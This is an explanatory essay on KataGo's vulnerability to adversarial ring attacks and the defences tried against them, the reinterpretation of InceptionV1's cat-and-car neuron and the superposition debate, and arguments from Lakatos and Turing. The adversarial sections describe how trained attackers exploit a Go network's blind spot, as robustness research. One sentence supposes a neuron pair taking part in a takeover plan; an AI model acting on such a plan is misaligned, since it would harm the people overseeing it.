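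This works for three stones in a row. The end stones have three liberties each and the middle one has two, so the middle stone receives 3 from each side and adds its own 2 to get 8. The method also works for groups that branch, because each liberty can reach a given stone by only one route, though the count needs some correction for empty points that touch two stones.

In a ring, each liberty can reach a stone by two routes. For example, a ring of 16 stones has 8 liberties if every second stone has one liberty of its own and the others have none. The table shows the counts as they arrive at one of the stones without a liberty.

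| Steps | Count from one side | Count from the other side | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 15 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 31 | 16 | 16 | 32 |

After 8 steps, the total happens to be right. After 15, the network has counted every liberty twice, once from each direction around the ring, so its total is 16 instead of 8. The total then keeps growing because the counts don't record which liberties they already include. A group with 16 liberties would be in little danger, which would explain why KataGo doesn't defend its rings.

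Replacing the stone on the far side of the ring, which has no liberties, with an opponent's stone leaves a bent line of 15 stones with the same 8 liberties. The count adds four liberties from each side and then stays at 8, however many more steps follow.

A network could count correctly around rings by keeping track of the points it had already counted, but Wu thought that training did little to favour this more complicated method. He estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary games, so random testing could miss them. Small rings around a single eye are common, and a few layers are enough to recognise them. Wu was more than 70% confident that his account was broadly right.

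### Evidence from broken rings

The post's author doubted that this was the whole explanation, since KataGo solves simpler problems in which a surrounding group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that those problems contain no large ring. He had edited many of the positions that KataGo misjudged, and found that the misjudgement went away when he broke the ring, even if the inner stones remained surrounded. It made no difference whether most of the liberties were inside or outside.

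These edits are strong evidence that the ring itself causes the error. They are weaker evidence for double counting, because a network that treated every large ring as safe, without counting anything, would produce the same results.

Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on similar pairs of positions. They recoloured or moved one or two stones to break a ring while leaving the liberty counts, the best moves and the safety of every group unchanged. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels (sets of activations with one value for each point) differed across the whole board. Earlier layers had no comparable difference. The difference disappeared when they made a similar change to a ring that was already broken.

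The same channels also differed between this network and a later version trained on ring positions, so they are a plausible place to look for the cause of the error. However, Wang and colleagues did not alter the channels to see whether KataGo's judgement changed, and they think the cause may lie in earlier layers.

The double-counting explanation also has to account for KataGo's inputs. A hand-written routine gives the network liberty counts, so the correct number should be available when a ring has only two or three liberties left. Yet KataGo's confidence often stays high until one move before the capture. If the network keeps a wrong count of its own, it must also be relying on that count when the input gives a different one.

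### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from ring positions and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary had practically stopped winning against KataGo with search. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the new network with 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later KataGo networks and tried two further defences. The first was to train KataGo over nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary, and a new adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The second was to replace the convolutional network with a transformer.

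| Defended program | Visits per move | Attack | Won by the attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift of two stones | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | Ring | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Ring | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | Ring, by the ninth adversary | 59% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | Ring, by the ninth adversary | 42% |
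| After nine rounds | 512 | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 81% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | Ring, by the same separate adversary | 4% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | Ring | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then can't take one back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. This mistake doesn't involve rings, but most of the reliable attacks were new versions of the ring, with a different size, location or set of stones inside. People can defend against all these versions the same way, by capturing the weak group inside the ring in time.

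Training on positions from the 65% attack helped KataGo defend against it. That attack then won only 3% of games against the May 2024 network with 4,096 visits, but an attack using a new version of the ring won 75%.

Over the nine rounds, KataGo with at least 16 visits typically beat all the adversaries it had trained against, but lost to new ones. Another reply to the post had suggested that KataGo might instead get stuck in a cycle, learning to avoid rings in one corner, losing to rings in another, and forgetting the first defence while learning the second. The nine rounds aren't a clean test of this suggestion, because the games from earlier rounds stayed in the training data.

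The newest network in these experiments dates from May 2024. Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger networks that KataGo began releasing that month, so their win rates may not hold for KataGo networks from 2025 or 2026.

### What the transformer changes

The transformer result weakens the convolution part of Wu's explanation. In a transformer, distant parts of the board can exchange information within a single layer, so the network doesn't have to pass counts from neighbour to neighbour. Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer from scratch through self-play. It played at about the level of top professionals and beat professionals in two of three games. The original adversary, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. An adapted version won 78% even when the transformer used 65,536 visits.

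Wu had written that he didn't know whether a transformer would do better, only that it was easier to see why a convolutional network would fail. A transformer could also learn to count some liberties twice, but convolution would not be the cause.

Tseng and colleagues considered whether their 16-layer transformer was too small to take in a whole ring. They think a slightly deeper one would do no better, because theirs misjudged a ring even on an 11 by 11 board, but they do not rule out that a much deeper one would do better. They suspect that self-play training is the cause, since a program that only plays opponents like itself may never have to deal with a ring.

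The transformer doesn't weaken the part of Wu's explanation that relies on rings being rare. But rarity can't fully explain the later failures either, because KataGo played many games against opponents that specialised in rings during the nine rounds and still lost to new ones.

### Four readings of the failure

KataGo's misjudgment of ring-shaped groups has several features of an important failure. The error recurs, a small relevant edit removes it, and people who know the game don't make it. But there are still at least four ways researchers could describe what KataGo has or hasn't learned.

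| Reading | What it predicts |
| --- | --- |
| The network lacks the concept of a liberty | Frequent errors about liberties in groups of all shapes |
| It has a different concept that agrees on branching groups | The same kind of error for all large rings, and none for branching groups |
| It has the concept over a limited range | Correct judgements within the range, and no particular pattern of errors outside it |
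| It has the concept but fails to apply it | The correct information is available inside the network, and more time or a reminder should help |

The hardest interpretation to defend is that KataGo lacks the concept altogether. A program that often misjudged liberties would be unlikely to play better than every human, and breaking the ring should not have corrected its errors. But some of KataGo's success may be due to the hand-written liberty counts rather than to anything it learned.

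Wu's explanation supports the view that the network has a different concept. One reply to the post describes two possible concepts. The first is the set of all empty points next to a group. The second is a running total that adds up the liberties of each stone and its neighbours, without going straight back to the stone it just came from, and subtracts for empty points that the group touches from several sides. The two agree on branching groups, much as quus agrees with addition on small numbers. The first is simpler to state, but the second takes less memory to compute because it doesn't need to record which points it has visited.

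With the defences, KataGo learned to handle some rings but not others, which counts against the simple form of this reading. If it still used the running total, it should have kept losing to the old rings, and if it had switched to the correct concept, it should have coped with the new ones. Someone could still defend this reading by saying that training had added exceptions to the running total, but a running total with exceptions is hard to distinguish from a concept with a limited range.

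Not all the errors involved rings. Partway through its training, Wang and colleagues' adversary regularly won when KataGo played without search by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, most of which were not rings. The attack almost never worked against KataGo with 4,096 visits, but it suggests that the network's own judgement of liberties was also unreliable for some large groups that were not rings.

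The limited-range reading fits these results best, since each round of training seems to have extended the range to rings like those KataGo had just encountered. It is also the weakest claim, and unless someone states the range in advance, a defender can say that every new failure falls outside it.

Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. This improvement is weak evidence that the network had the concept but failed to apply it. Extra search might correct such a failure, as more time helps a person who has made a slip, but search can also reveal a capture by playing out the moves one at a time, even if the network does not represent how many liberties the ring has.

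Some errors also persisted with much more search. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits per move, it still chose a losing move with 1 billion visits. The best evidence for this reading is that the input included the correct liberty counts. But a hand-written routine supplies those counts, and the network seems not to use them for rings, so they show little about what the network has learned.

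A more direct test would be to train a probe to read the number of liberties from the activations for branching groups, then run it on rings. If Wu is right, the probe's count should be far too high for a ring and correct once the ring is broken. Researchers could then lower the count in the activations and see whether KataGo's confidence fell. If it did, they would have good evidence that KataGo had learned a different concept, and of which one it had learned. According to a reply to the post, one group had studied a problem related to liberty counting but had made little progress.

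### Natural abstractions

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* relates KataGo's failure to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world lends itself to being divided up in certain ways, so very different learners will arrive at many of the same concepts. Because Go has simple rules and few basic concepts, the author had been certain that a program as strong as KataGo would have learned liberties and living groups robustly. KataGo had instead learned something similar but fragile, which seemed to the author "a point against" the hypothesis. How much it counted against the hypothesis would depend on whether KataGo had one or two faults that further training could fix, or endlessly many.

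One reply made the objection more precise. If a concept is natural, learners should tend to learn it rather than a slightly different one. KataGo seems to have learned a slightly different one, which matches the real concept in nearly all ordinary games but differs enough for a weak player to exploit.

The reply that described the running total disputed how much this shows. It argued that ordinary games contain too few large rings for the data to distinguish the two concepts well, so a network could learn one rather than the other because it is slightly easier to compute. On this view, the human concept comes naturally to someone who can see the whole group at once, while the running total comes naturally to a network that passes information between neighbours. The transformer's failure makes this contrast less convincing.

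Another commenter thought KataGo had almost learned the natural concept, and expected that methods for making networks more robust would bring it closer. Tseng and colleagues' experiments only partly support this. Training made the attacks harder, but neither the nine rounds nor KataGo's own training on ring positions, which had gone on for almost a year and a half by May 2024, produced a network that could handle rings in general.

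The case counts most clearly against a strict version of the hypothesis, that every capable learner of Go acquires the human concept of a liberty. If KataGo's concept does differ, that one program refutes the strict version. A weaker version, that learners only tend to converge, is harder to contradict. Wu found that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo all badly misjudged rings in test positions, so these programs may well have converged, but on a concept that differs from the human one. They learned in much the same way, through self-play, so their agreement is only weak evidence of what very different learners would do.

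## A neuron for cats and cars, reinterpreted

InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014, became famous for unit 4e:55 (number 55 in layer 4e), which responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a unit, or neuron, polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata calls the cat-and-car neuron the most famous example. He, Chris Olah and several colleagues had presented it in the 2020 paper *Zoom In*. The original description, quoted by Astral Codex Ten in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023), also mentioned cat legs.

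### Two neurons, five concepts

The leading explanation for such neurons was superposition. If every concept needed its own neuron, a network with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. This causes little trouble as long as those concepts rarely occur together.

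Astral Codex Ten illustrates the idea with two neurons that encode five concepts. In this version, the five pairs of activations are directions spaced evenly around a circle:

| Picture shows | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cup | 1 | 0 |
| Cat | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Car | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Tree | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Boat | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Later neurons can read each concept with a weighted sum that uses the numbers in its row. For example,

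cat score = 0.31 × neuron 1 + 0.95 × neuron 2

A picture of a cat scores 1 for "cat", 0.31 for "cup" and "car", and −0.81 for "tree" and "boat", so a cut-off at 0.5 correctly selects only "cat". Neuron 2 is active for both cats and cars, so it looks polysemantic when viewed alone, but the network can still distinguish the two.

The method fails for some pictures that show two of the things. A picture of a cat and a tree gives activations of −0.50 and 0.36. The scores for "cat" and "tree" are only 0.19 each, while "car" scores 0.62, so the network detects a car and misses both the cat and the tree.

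If networks work like this, the things that activate a neuron may have nothing in common, and a researcher can learn very little from a list of them. That is why many researchers turned from single neurons to sparse autoencoders, which they use to look for directions across many neurons.

*Zoom In* also described a group of connected neurons in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. The researchers thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to use. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, which would be like having the five pairs of activations above without anything that calculates the car score. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second example of the right kind.

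### The V shape

Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, a startup that studies the insides of networks, published his essay on 15 October 2026. In a passage that the blog thezvi quotes, he describes opening the grid of pictures that excite the cat-and-car neuron, which he had seen hundreds of times. For the first time, he asked himself what one thing they might all show. He almost immediately concluded that this was a V-shape neuron, "not a cat and car neuron".

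The neuron responds to cat faces, which narrow to a point at the chin, and to the fronts of cars, which come to a point when seen at an angle. HeadTopics reported in *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* that a pool table's corner and a bullet train's nose also excite it, while round shapes suppress it. IBTimes UK, in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, adds that fox faces and V-shaped flames excite it. A dobermann's face and a snail's shell don't, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

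HeadTopics also reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature they share. The revised claim is easier to defend, because a neuron that responds to V shapes will detect many cats and cars. But the revision makes it less clear whether the neuron responds only to the V shape, or would respond more strongly to a cat's face than to a pool-table corner with the same outline.

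Cammarata has broader evidence from retraining InceptionV1. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, which comes after 4e. When he improved the network's architecture without changing its size or training data, he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

He also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run short of neurons, the small versions should have had more neurons that mix arbitrary concepts. He reports that their neurons instead represented coarser concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one had separate neurons for specific kinds.

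This is better evidence against superposition than the V shape, because the hypothesis predicts something about small networks that the experiment could have confirmed. But it depends on Cammarata's judgement of which neurons are interpretable. The improved networks also differ from the original, so finding interpretable neurons in them doesn't show that the original's neurons were interpretable too. To address this, he retrained the original design and followed the least interpretable neurons he could find. He reports that they had spread to related concepts rather than arbitrary ones.

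### What the car refutes

Suppose that researchers had first labelled 4e:55 "cat". A car that strongly excited it would refute the claim that the neuron responds strongly only to cats. It would leave open whether the neuron has two concepts, one broader concept that covers cats and cars, or no concept at all. More cats and cars cannot decide between these possibilities, but other pictures can:

| Picture | If it detects cats and cars | If it detects V shapes |
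| --- | --- | --- |
| Cat's face from the front | Active | Active |
| Cat curled up in a ball | Active | Not active |
| Pointed front of a car, seen at an angle | Active | Active |
| Rounded front of a car | Active | Not active |
| Corner of a pool table | Not active | Active |
| Pool ball | Not active | Not active |

The pool-table corner activates the neuron, which counts against the view that it detects only cats and cars. It doesn't count against superposition, because that hypothesis doesn't predict which concepts share a neuron, so pool tables can be added to the list. Superposition would not as easily explain why the neuron responds to many kinds of pointed things but not to a curled-up cat or a round-fronted car.

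The neuron may have no concept if no description predicts its activations better than a list of the pictures already tried. That conclusion is always provisional, because someone may later find a better description. In another passage quoted by thezvi, Cammarata similarly writes that polysemanticity is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". A neuron can look like an arbitrary mixture because the tools or explanations are poor, or because the network has learned badly.

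In his example from a large language model, one neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to apparently random characters in web addresses and to some Bengali text. When he decoded the web addresses, he found words with "pr" in them, and he reports a similar result for the Bengali. This explanation is convincing because decoding is a fixed procedure that could have produced any word, so nobody had to stretch the meaning of "pr" to make the web addresses fit.

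### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by responding to one thing, then extends to related things, and then to things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so anyone who saw only the first and last steps would think the neuron combined unrelated things.

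Each link in this chain is a real similarity, but the kind of similarity changes. "Iy" and "diy" share letters, while "diy" and "do it yourself" share a meaning. If any kind of similarity can serve as a link, a short chain can connect almost anything. Cats and cars are two steps apart, through the word "jaguar", which names both a cat and a make of car. Someone could therefore have explained 4e:55 as recursive generalization without noticing the V shape.

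Researchers can test the explanation by watching a neuron during training, as Cammarata reports doing. The "iy" neuron should respond first to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". If it had begun responding to "iy" and "do it yourself" at the same time, before "diy", the chain would be the wrong explanation, even if it seemed plausible afterwards.

### Counting neurons with one job

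One reinterpreted neuron is weak evidence about neurons in general, so Cammarata also estimated how many have one main meaning. The figures for GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model with 307,200 neurons, come from the Hindustan Times. Those for Qwen3-32B, a more recent model from Alibaba, come from the essay.

| Model and year of the audit | What the audit counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
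| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons interpretable by the most generous measure | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Poles with one main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Poles with two related jobs | About 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Poles not yet understood | About 2–4% |

A neuron in such a model can have positive or negative activations, and a pole is one end of that range. Counting poles makes neurons look simpler than counting whole neurons does. If a neuron activates positively on recipes and negatively on legal contracts, it appears in an audit of poles as two poles that each respond to one topic, even though the neuron responds to two unrelated topics.

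The 1.7% and 90% figures are therefore not directly comparable, as thezvi also points out, because the models, the things counted and the standards all differ. Comparing only the GPT-2 XL figures keeps the model the same, but the standards still differ. In the 2023 project, GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron and then tried to predict the neuron's activations from it, so a neuron with one clear meaning could still fail if GPT-4 described it badly. The new audit counts each neuron's main meanings, and Cammarata had better tools for identifying them.

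The choice of which activations to count matters much more than sampling error. For a random sample of 500, a share of 70% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. Whether an auditor decides that it responds to one topic or several depends on how weak an activation they count, and on whether they treat ships and steam engines as one topic. In sets that he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered strong activations. He notes that these samples were small and warns readers not to treat any of the percentages as precise.

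The *Titanic* neuron also activated in some apparently unrelated contexts. In many of them, the next word was "boat", a pattern the auditing tool had missed because it examined only earlier words. Here too, others can check the explanation by reading the next word.

### The critics

Some readers called the essay a historic result. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thought Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning was too loose, and that several of the examples still looked polysemantic.

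The objection applies strongly to the audit figures, because a looser definition raises the percentage without any change in the network. Cammarata answers that little depends on the exact number, and that the reason things share a neuron matters more. This is a reasonable defence of his explanation, but it makes the 90% figure much less impressive.

Nanda also worries that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee understanding all of it. The Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that takes part in a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Labels for single neurons would not reveal such a combination. Even GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, too many for anyone to check by hand. This objection would still apply if every neuron had only one meaning.

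*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports two harsher reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and had promised a more detailed technical paper.

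### The technical companion

That paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November 2026, with Cammarata as a co-author. It reports on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is not the model in the essay's audit, so it doesn't confirm the 90% figure, but it does replace some of the essay's judgements with measurements.

Each time the model processed a text, Tigges and colleagues first removed the weakest 92.2% of activations from most of its neurons. This raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, which supports focusing on strong activations. They then grouped each neuron's activations by what caused them and how later neurons used them. Most neurons had a single group, or one group that mattered far more than the others. This method partly answers Nanda's complaint about definitions, because it sorts a neuron's jobs by their role in the network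 rather than by whether they seem alike to a reader.

They also used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A model that read only the description predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, when the alternative was random text.
- Activations simulated from the description made up for 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of the damage that could be made up.
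- Texts written from the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These tests could have failed, so passing them is better evidence than fitting a list of examples. But random text is an easy comparison. Suppose a neuron responds only to Colorado and its description is "American states". The description will fit every passage that makes the neuron fire, and few random passages will mention a state, so it will score well despite being much too broad. Testing it on passages about Utah would reveal the mistake.

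Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic. One such neuron is enough to refute the claim that networks never combine unrelated things in a neuron. It doesn't refute Cammarata's position, which is that networks group related things together everywhere, or with too few exceptions to matter. Reinterpreting 4e:55 weakens the case for superposition by removing its best-known example, but it doesn't refute the claim that some networks use superposition.

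In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that researchers need no more neurons than sparse autoencoder features to account for a language model's computation. This is another reason to study neurons directly, though some of those neurons could still be polysemantic.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron made the model more likely to write "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires had not mentioned the name.

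Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. That figure describes the output in each case, so it does not estimate how many neurons respond to unrelated inputs.

"John" is a good redescription because it leads to new predictions. The neuron might also be active when the model has to predict the name of the author of *Paradise Lost*, John Milton, but should not help it predict the name of the author of *Frankenstein*, Mary Shelley. Switching the neuron off should then make "John" less likely in the first case and have little effect in the second.

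### Lakatos and the stretched concept

Almost any list of things fits some description. Cats, cars and pool tables are all "physical objects", and they are all "things that people photograph". Researchers therefore risk defending the claim that a neuron has one concept by changing the concept whenever they find an exception.

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of mathematics, studied such manoeuvres in *Proofs and Refutations*. His main example is a formula about solids with flat faces:

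corners − edges + faces = 2

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a spiky solid with 12 corners, 30 edges and 12 faces shaped like five-pointed stars gives 12 − 30 + 12 = −6. A defender of the formula can reply that the solid really has 60 triangular faces, five for each star. On that count it also has 32 corners and 90 edges, and 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. Redescribing the same solid has turned a counterexample into a confirming case, a move Lakatos called monster-adjustment. The defender could instead declare that the spiky object is not a proper solid, which Lakatos called monster-barring.

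Lakatos also observed that a statement can usually be made true by reading its terms narrowly enough, and false by reading them widely enough. The claim that 4e:55 detects V shapes has two parts, and stretching "V shape" affects them in opposite ways:

1. Everything that strongly excites the neuron has a V shape.
2. Everything with a V shape strongly excites the neuron.

Widening the meaning of "V shape" makes the first part easier to defend and the second part harder, because more pictures count as V shapes, both among those that excite the neuron and among those that don't. Researchers who look only at pictures that excite the neuron test only the first part, so they can keep widening the concept without noticing that the second part is becoming harder to defend.

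The 2020 description includes cat legs. Two legs standing apart form an upside-down V, so a defender of the V-shape account can easily include them, but then tents and pointed roofs should excite the neuron too. A dobermann has a narrow, wedge-shaped face, so someone who knew only that the neuron detects pointed things might have expected it to respond to one. The neuron doesn't respond, but this supports the V-shape account only if its defenders explained in advance why a dobermann's face is the wrong shape.

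In his later work on scientific research programmes, Lakatos judged a change to a theory by whether it predicted new facts. A change that only accommodated known exceptions was a sign that the theory was degenerating. New predictions matter for a neuron's label because an unrelated phrase can fit the known pictures by luck. Suppose a researcher can think of 1,000 phrases that have nothing to do with the neuron, and each applies to a random 30% of pictures. A given phrase has a 0.3⁴ chance, or about 0.8%, of covering four pictures that excite the neuron, so about eight of the 1,000 phrases will cover all four.

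Now suppose the researcher chooses one of those eight phrases and tries it on ten new pictures, five of which excite the neuron. The chance that it sorts all ten correctly is 0.3⁵ × 0.7⁵, or about 0.04%. The pool-table corner and the bullet train count as new pictures only if Cammarata looked at them after he settled on the V shape. If they were already in the grid, they were among the pictures he chose the phrase to fit.

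A stricter test would begin with a definition, such as two fairly straight edges that meet at an angle of 40 to 100 degrees with the point facing down. Researchers would use the definition to sort new pictures before looking at the neuron's activations. Pictures that should not excite the neuron would be most useful if they closely resembled ones that should. A photograph of a cat edited to round its chin differs from the original only in the shape being tested, while a snail's shell differs from a cat's face in many other ways.

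The test should also include plain drawings of a V. If these excite the neuron as strongly as cat faces with the same outline, the V shape alone explains its response to cats. If the cat faces always excite it more, fur, eyes or ears must matter too.

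## Turing on general claims about machines

After a failure like KataGo's, people sometimes conclude that no machine could ever understand Go. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing examined several arguments for similarly sweeping conclusions. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, and replaced it with a question about a game.

In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often. He admitted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what people do. Such a machine could lose the game, so losing would not prove that it couldn't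 think.

Turing asked "whether there are imaginable computers which would do well" in the imitation game, not whether all computers would, or whether those of 1950 would. The claim at issue is therefore that at least one such computer could exist. He simplified the question by using the fact that digital computers are universal. Given enough storage, enough speed and the right program, any one of them can imitate any machine that moves between a finite number of definite states. Asking about all such machines therefore reduces to asking whether some program would make one sufficiently large and fast computer play well. One program's failure doesn't settle this, because another program might succeed.

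### Every machine so far

Many people told Turing that nobody would ever make a machine do X. His list of suggestions for X included being kind, having a sense of humour, learning from experience and enjoying strawberries and cream. People rarely gave reasons, but he suspected that they were reasoning like this:

1. No machine seen so far does X.
2. Machines that nobody has seen yet will be like the ones seen so far.
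3. So no machine will ever do X.

The second premise fails if the machines seen so far share a limitation that later ones won't have. Turing thought many of their limitations came from having very little storage. Until shortly before 1950, machines that could store even a thousand digits were very rare, and such a machine cannot vary its behaviour much. The computer at Manchester could already store about 165,000 binary digits. He expected a billion digits, about 6,000 times as many, to be enough for the imitation game.

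Turing compared the argument that no machine will ever do X, because none has done it so far, to the reasoning of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Asking more children in the same village would not correct their mistake, and testing more of today's machines has the same flaw. Three hundred successes on randomly chosen questions put an upper limit of about 1% on a system's failure rate. Three hundred failed machines don't provide a similar limit on the share of future machines that will do X, because nobody can draw a random sample from machines that don't exist yet.

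Turing objected only to some uses of induction. A burnt child who avoids fire generalises from experience, and succeeds because other fires burn too. But Turing thought human works and customs were poor material for induction, and that reliable results required looking at "a very large part of space-time". By that standard, the failures of existing machines support a prediction about machines of similar size and design, but not about all machines.

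### A petty triumph

The argument Turing called the mathematical objection starts from a theorem rather than a sample. He had proved a version of the theorem in the 1930s. According to the theorem, for every digital computer that answers yes-or-no questions, even one with unlimited storage, there is a question it will answer wrongly or never answer.

To outline the proof, call the computer M and suppose engineers build a second machine, D, that contains a copy of M. D uses its copy of M to predict whether D will ever answer "yes" to any question, and then does the opposite.

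| M's answer | What D does | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Never answers "yes" | No |
| No | Answers "yes" | Yes |
| None | Waits for ever | No |

M is wrong in the first two cases and silent in the third. Some people took the theorem to show that machines have a disability that the human mind does not:

1. Every digital computer fails on some question.
2. The human mind has no such limit.
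3. So the human mind can do something that no digital computer can.

Turing replied that people had asserted the second premise without proof. He added that people give wrong answers too often to feel very superior when a machine gives one.

The conclusion has another flaw. Every computer fails on some question, but it doesn't follow that they all fail on the same question, just as everyone has a birthday but we don't all have the same birthday. A computer that stores the right answer about D will succeed where M failed, though it will fail on some other question. Someone who finds a question that M gets wrong has therefore won what Turing called a "petty triumph" over M, but cannot triumph over all machines at once.

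An ordinary mistake by a neural network is even weaker evidence for a general claim about machines. Retraining may correct a network that mislabels a small square, whereas the theorem guarantees that M will fail.

The reply that people make mistakes too refutes the argument that anything that makes mistakes cannot think, since that argument would also rule out people. But someone can still argue that a network's mistakes differ in kind from people's, since people don't call a panda a gibbon because of noise too faint to see.

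### What Lovelace had no evidence for

In 1842, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Douglas Hartree quoted her in 1949 and added that her remark did not rule out equipment that could "think for itself", though the machines of her time had not seemed to have that property.

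Turing agreed, and pointed out that Hartree had not claimed that those machines lacked the property. Hartree had claimed only that Lovelace's evidence gave her no reason to believe they had it. To get from missing evidence to a missing property, someone needs another premise:

1. Nobody has found evidence that this machine has X.
2. If it had X, someone would have found evidence by now.
3. So it does not have X.

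How plausible the second premise is depends on how good the search was. Suppose that a tester thinks a network is as likely as not to have X, and uses a search that never reports X when it is absent. If the search finds X 80% of the time when it is present, then finding nothing lowers the tester's confidence from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%

If there is a 50% chance that a network has learned X, and a search would find X only 5% of the time when it is present, finding nothing lowers that chance to 49%. The early linear probes on Othello-GPT were a poor search because they tested for black and white discs, while the model encoded discs as "mine" and "yours".

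Babbage never finished the Analytical Engine, so nobody could examine it for the ability to originate something. Turing also gave a reason to think it might have had that ability. The Engine was a universal computer, so if some machine with a finite number of definite states can originate something, the Engine could have imitated that machine, given enough storage, enough speed and the right program.

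Lovelace's other point was that a machine does only what people know how to order it to do. Turing thought this was a strange thing to say about a machine that learns. He proposed starting with a simple program, like a child's mind, and educating it, and he expected its teacher to know little about what was happening inside it. Neural networks fit this description. KataGo's author chose how to train it but never told it to misjudge rings, and did not find out that it did until other people beat it.

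### Laws that nobody has found

Another argument concerned people rather than machines. Turing agreed that nobody can write down rules for what a person should do in every possible situation. A driver can follow the rule of stopping at a red light and going at a green one, but what if both come on together? He reconstructed the argument that some people built on this:

1. If each man had a complete set of rules of conduct, he would be no better than a machine.
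2. There are no such rules.
3. So men cannot be machines.

The conclusion doesn't follow. If a shape is a square, it has four corners. A long thin rectangle is not a square, but it still has four corners. In the same way, the first premise allows for machines that have no complete rules of conduct.

Turing gave an argument that men are not machines and called its mistake an undistributed middle, a fault in which the term that should connect two premises never covers everything in its class. Zentralwerkstatt's *A Syllogism in Turing's 1950 Paper* reconstructs the argument with that fault: all men have rules, machines have rules, so all men are machines. This version does have an undistributed middle, but its conclusion is the opposite of Turing's. Logicians would now call the mistake in the argument Turing gave denying the antecedent.

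Turing also considered a better version of the argument. He distinguished rules of conduct, which people can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature as they apply to a person's body. His example of a law was that if you pinch a man, he will squeak. If men are machines, then complete laws of behaviour govern them, so the following argument is valid:

1. If men are machines, complete laws of behaviour govern them.
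2. There are no such laws.
3. So men are not machines.

But nobody can establish the second premise. Scientific observation is the only way to find such laws, and Turing knew of no circumstances in which an observer could say, "We have searched enough."

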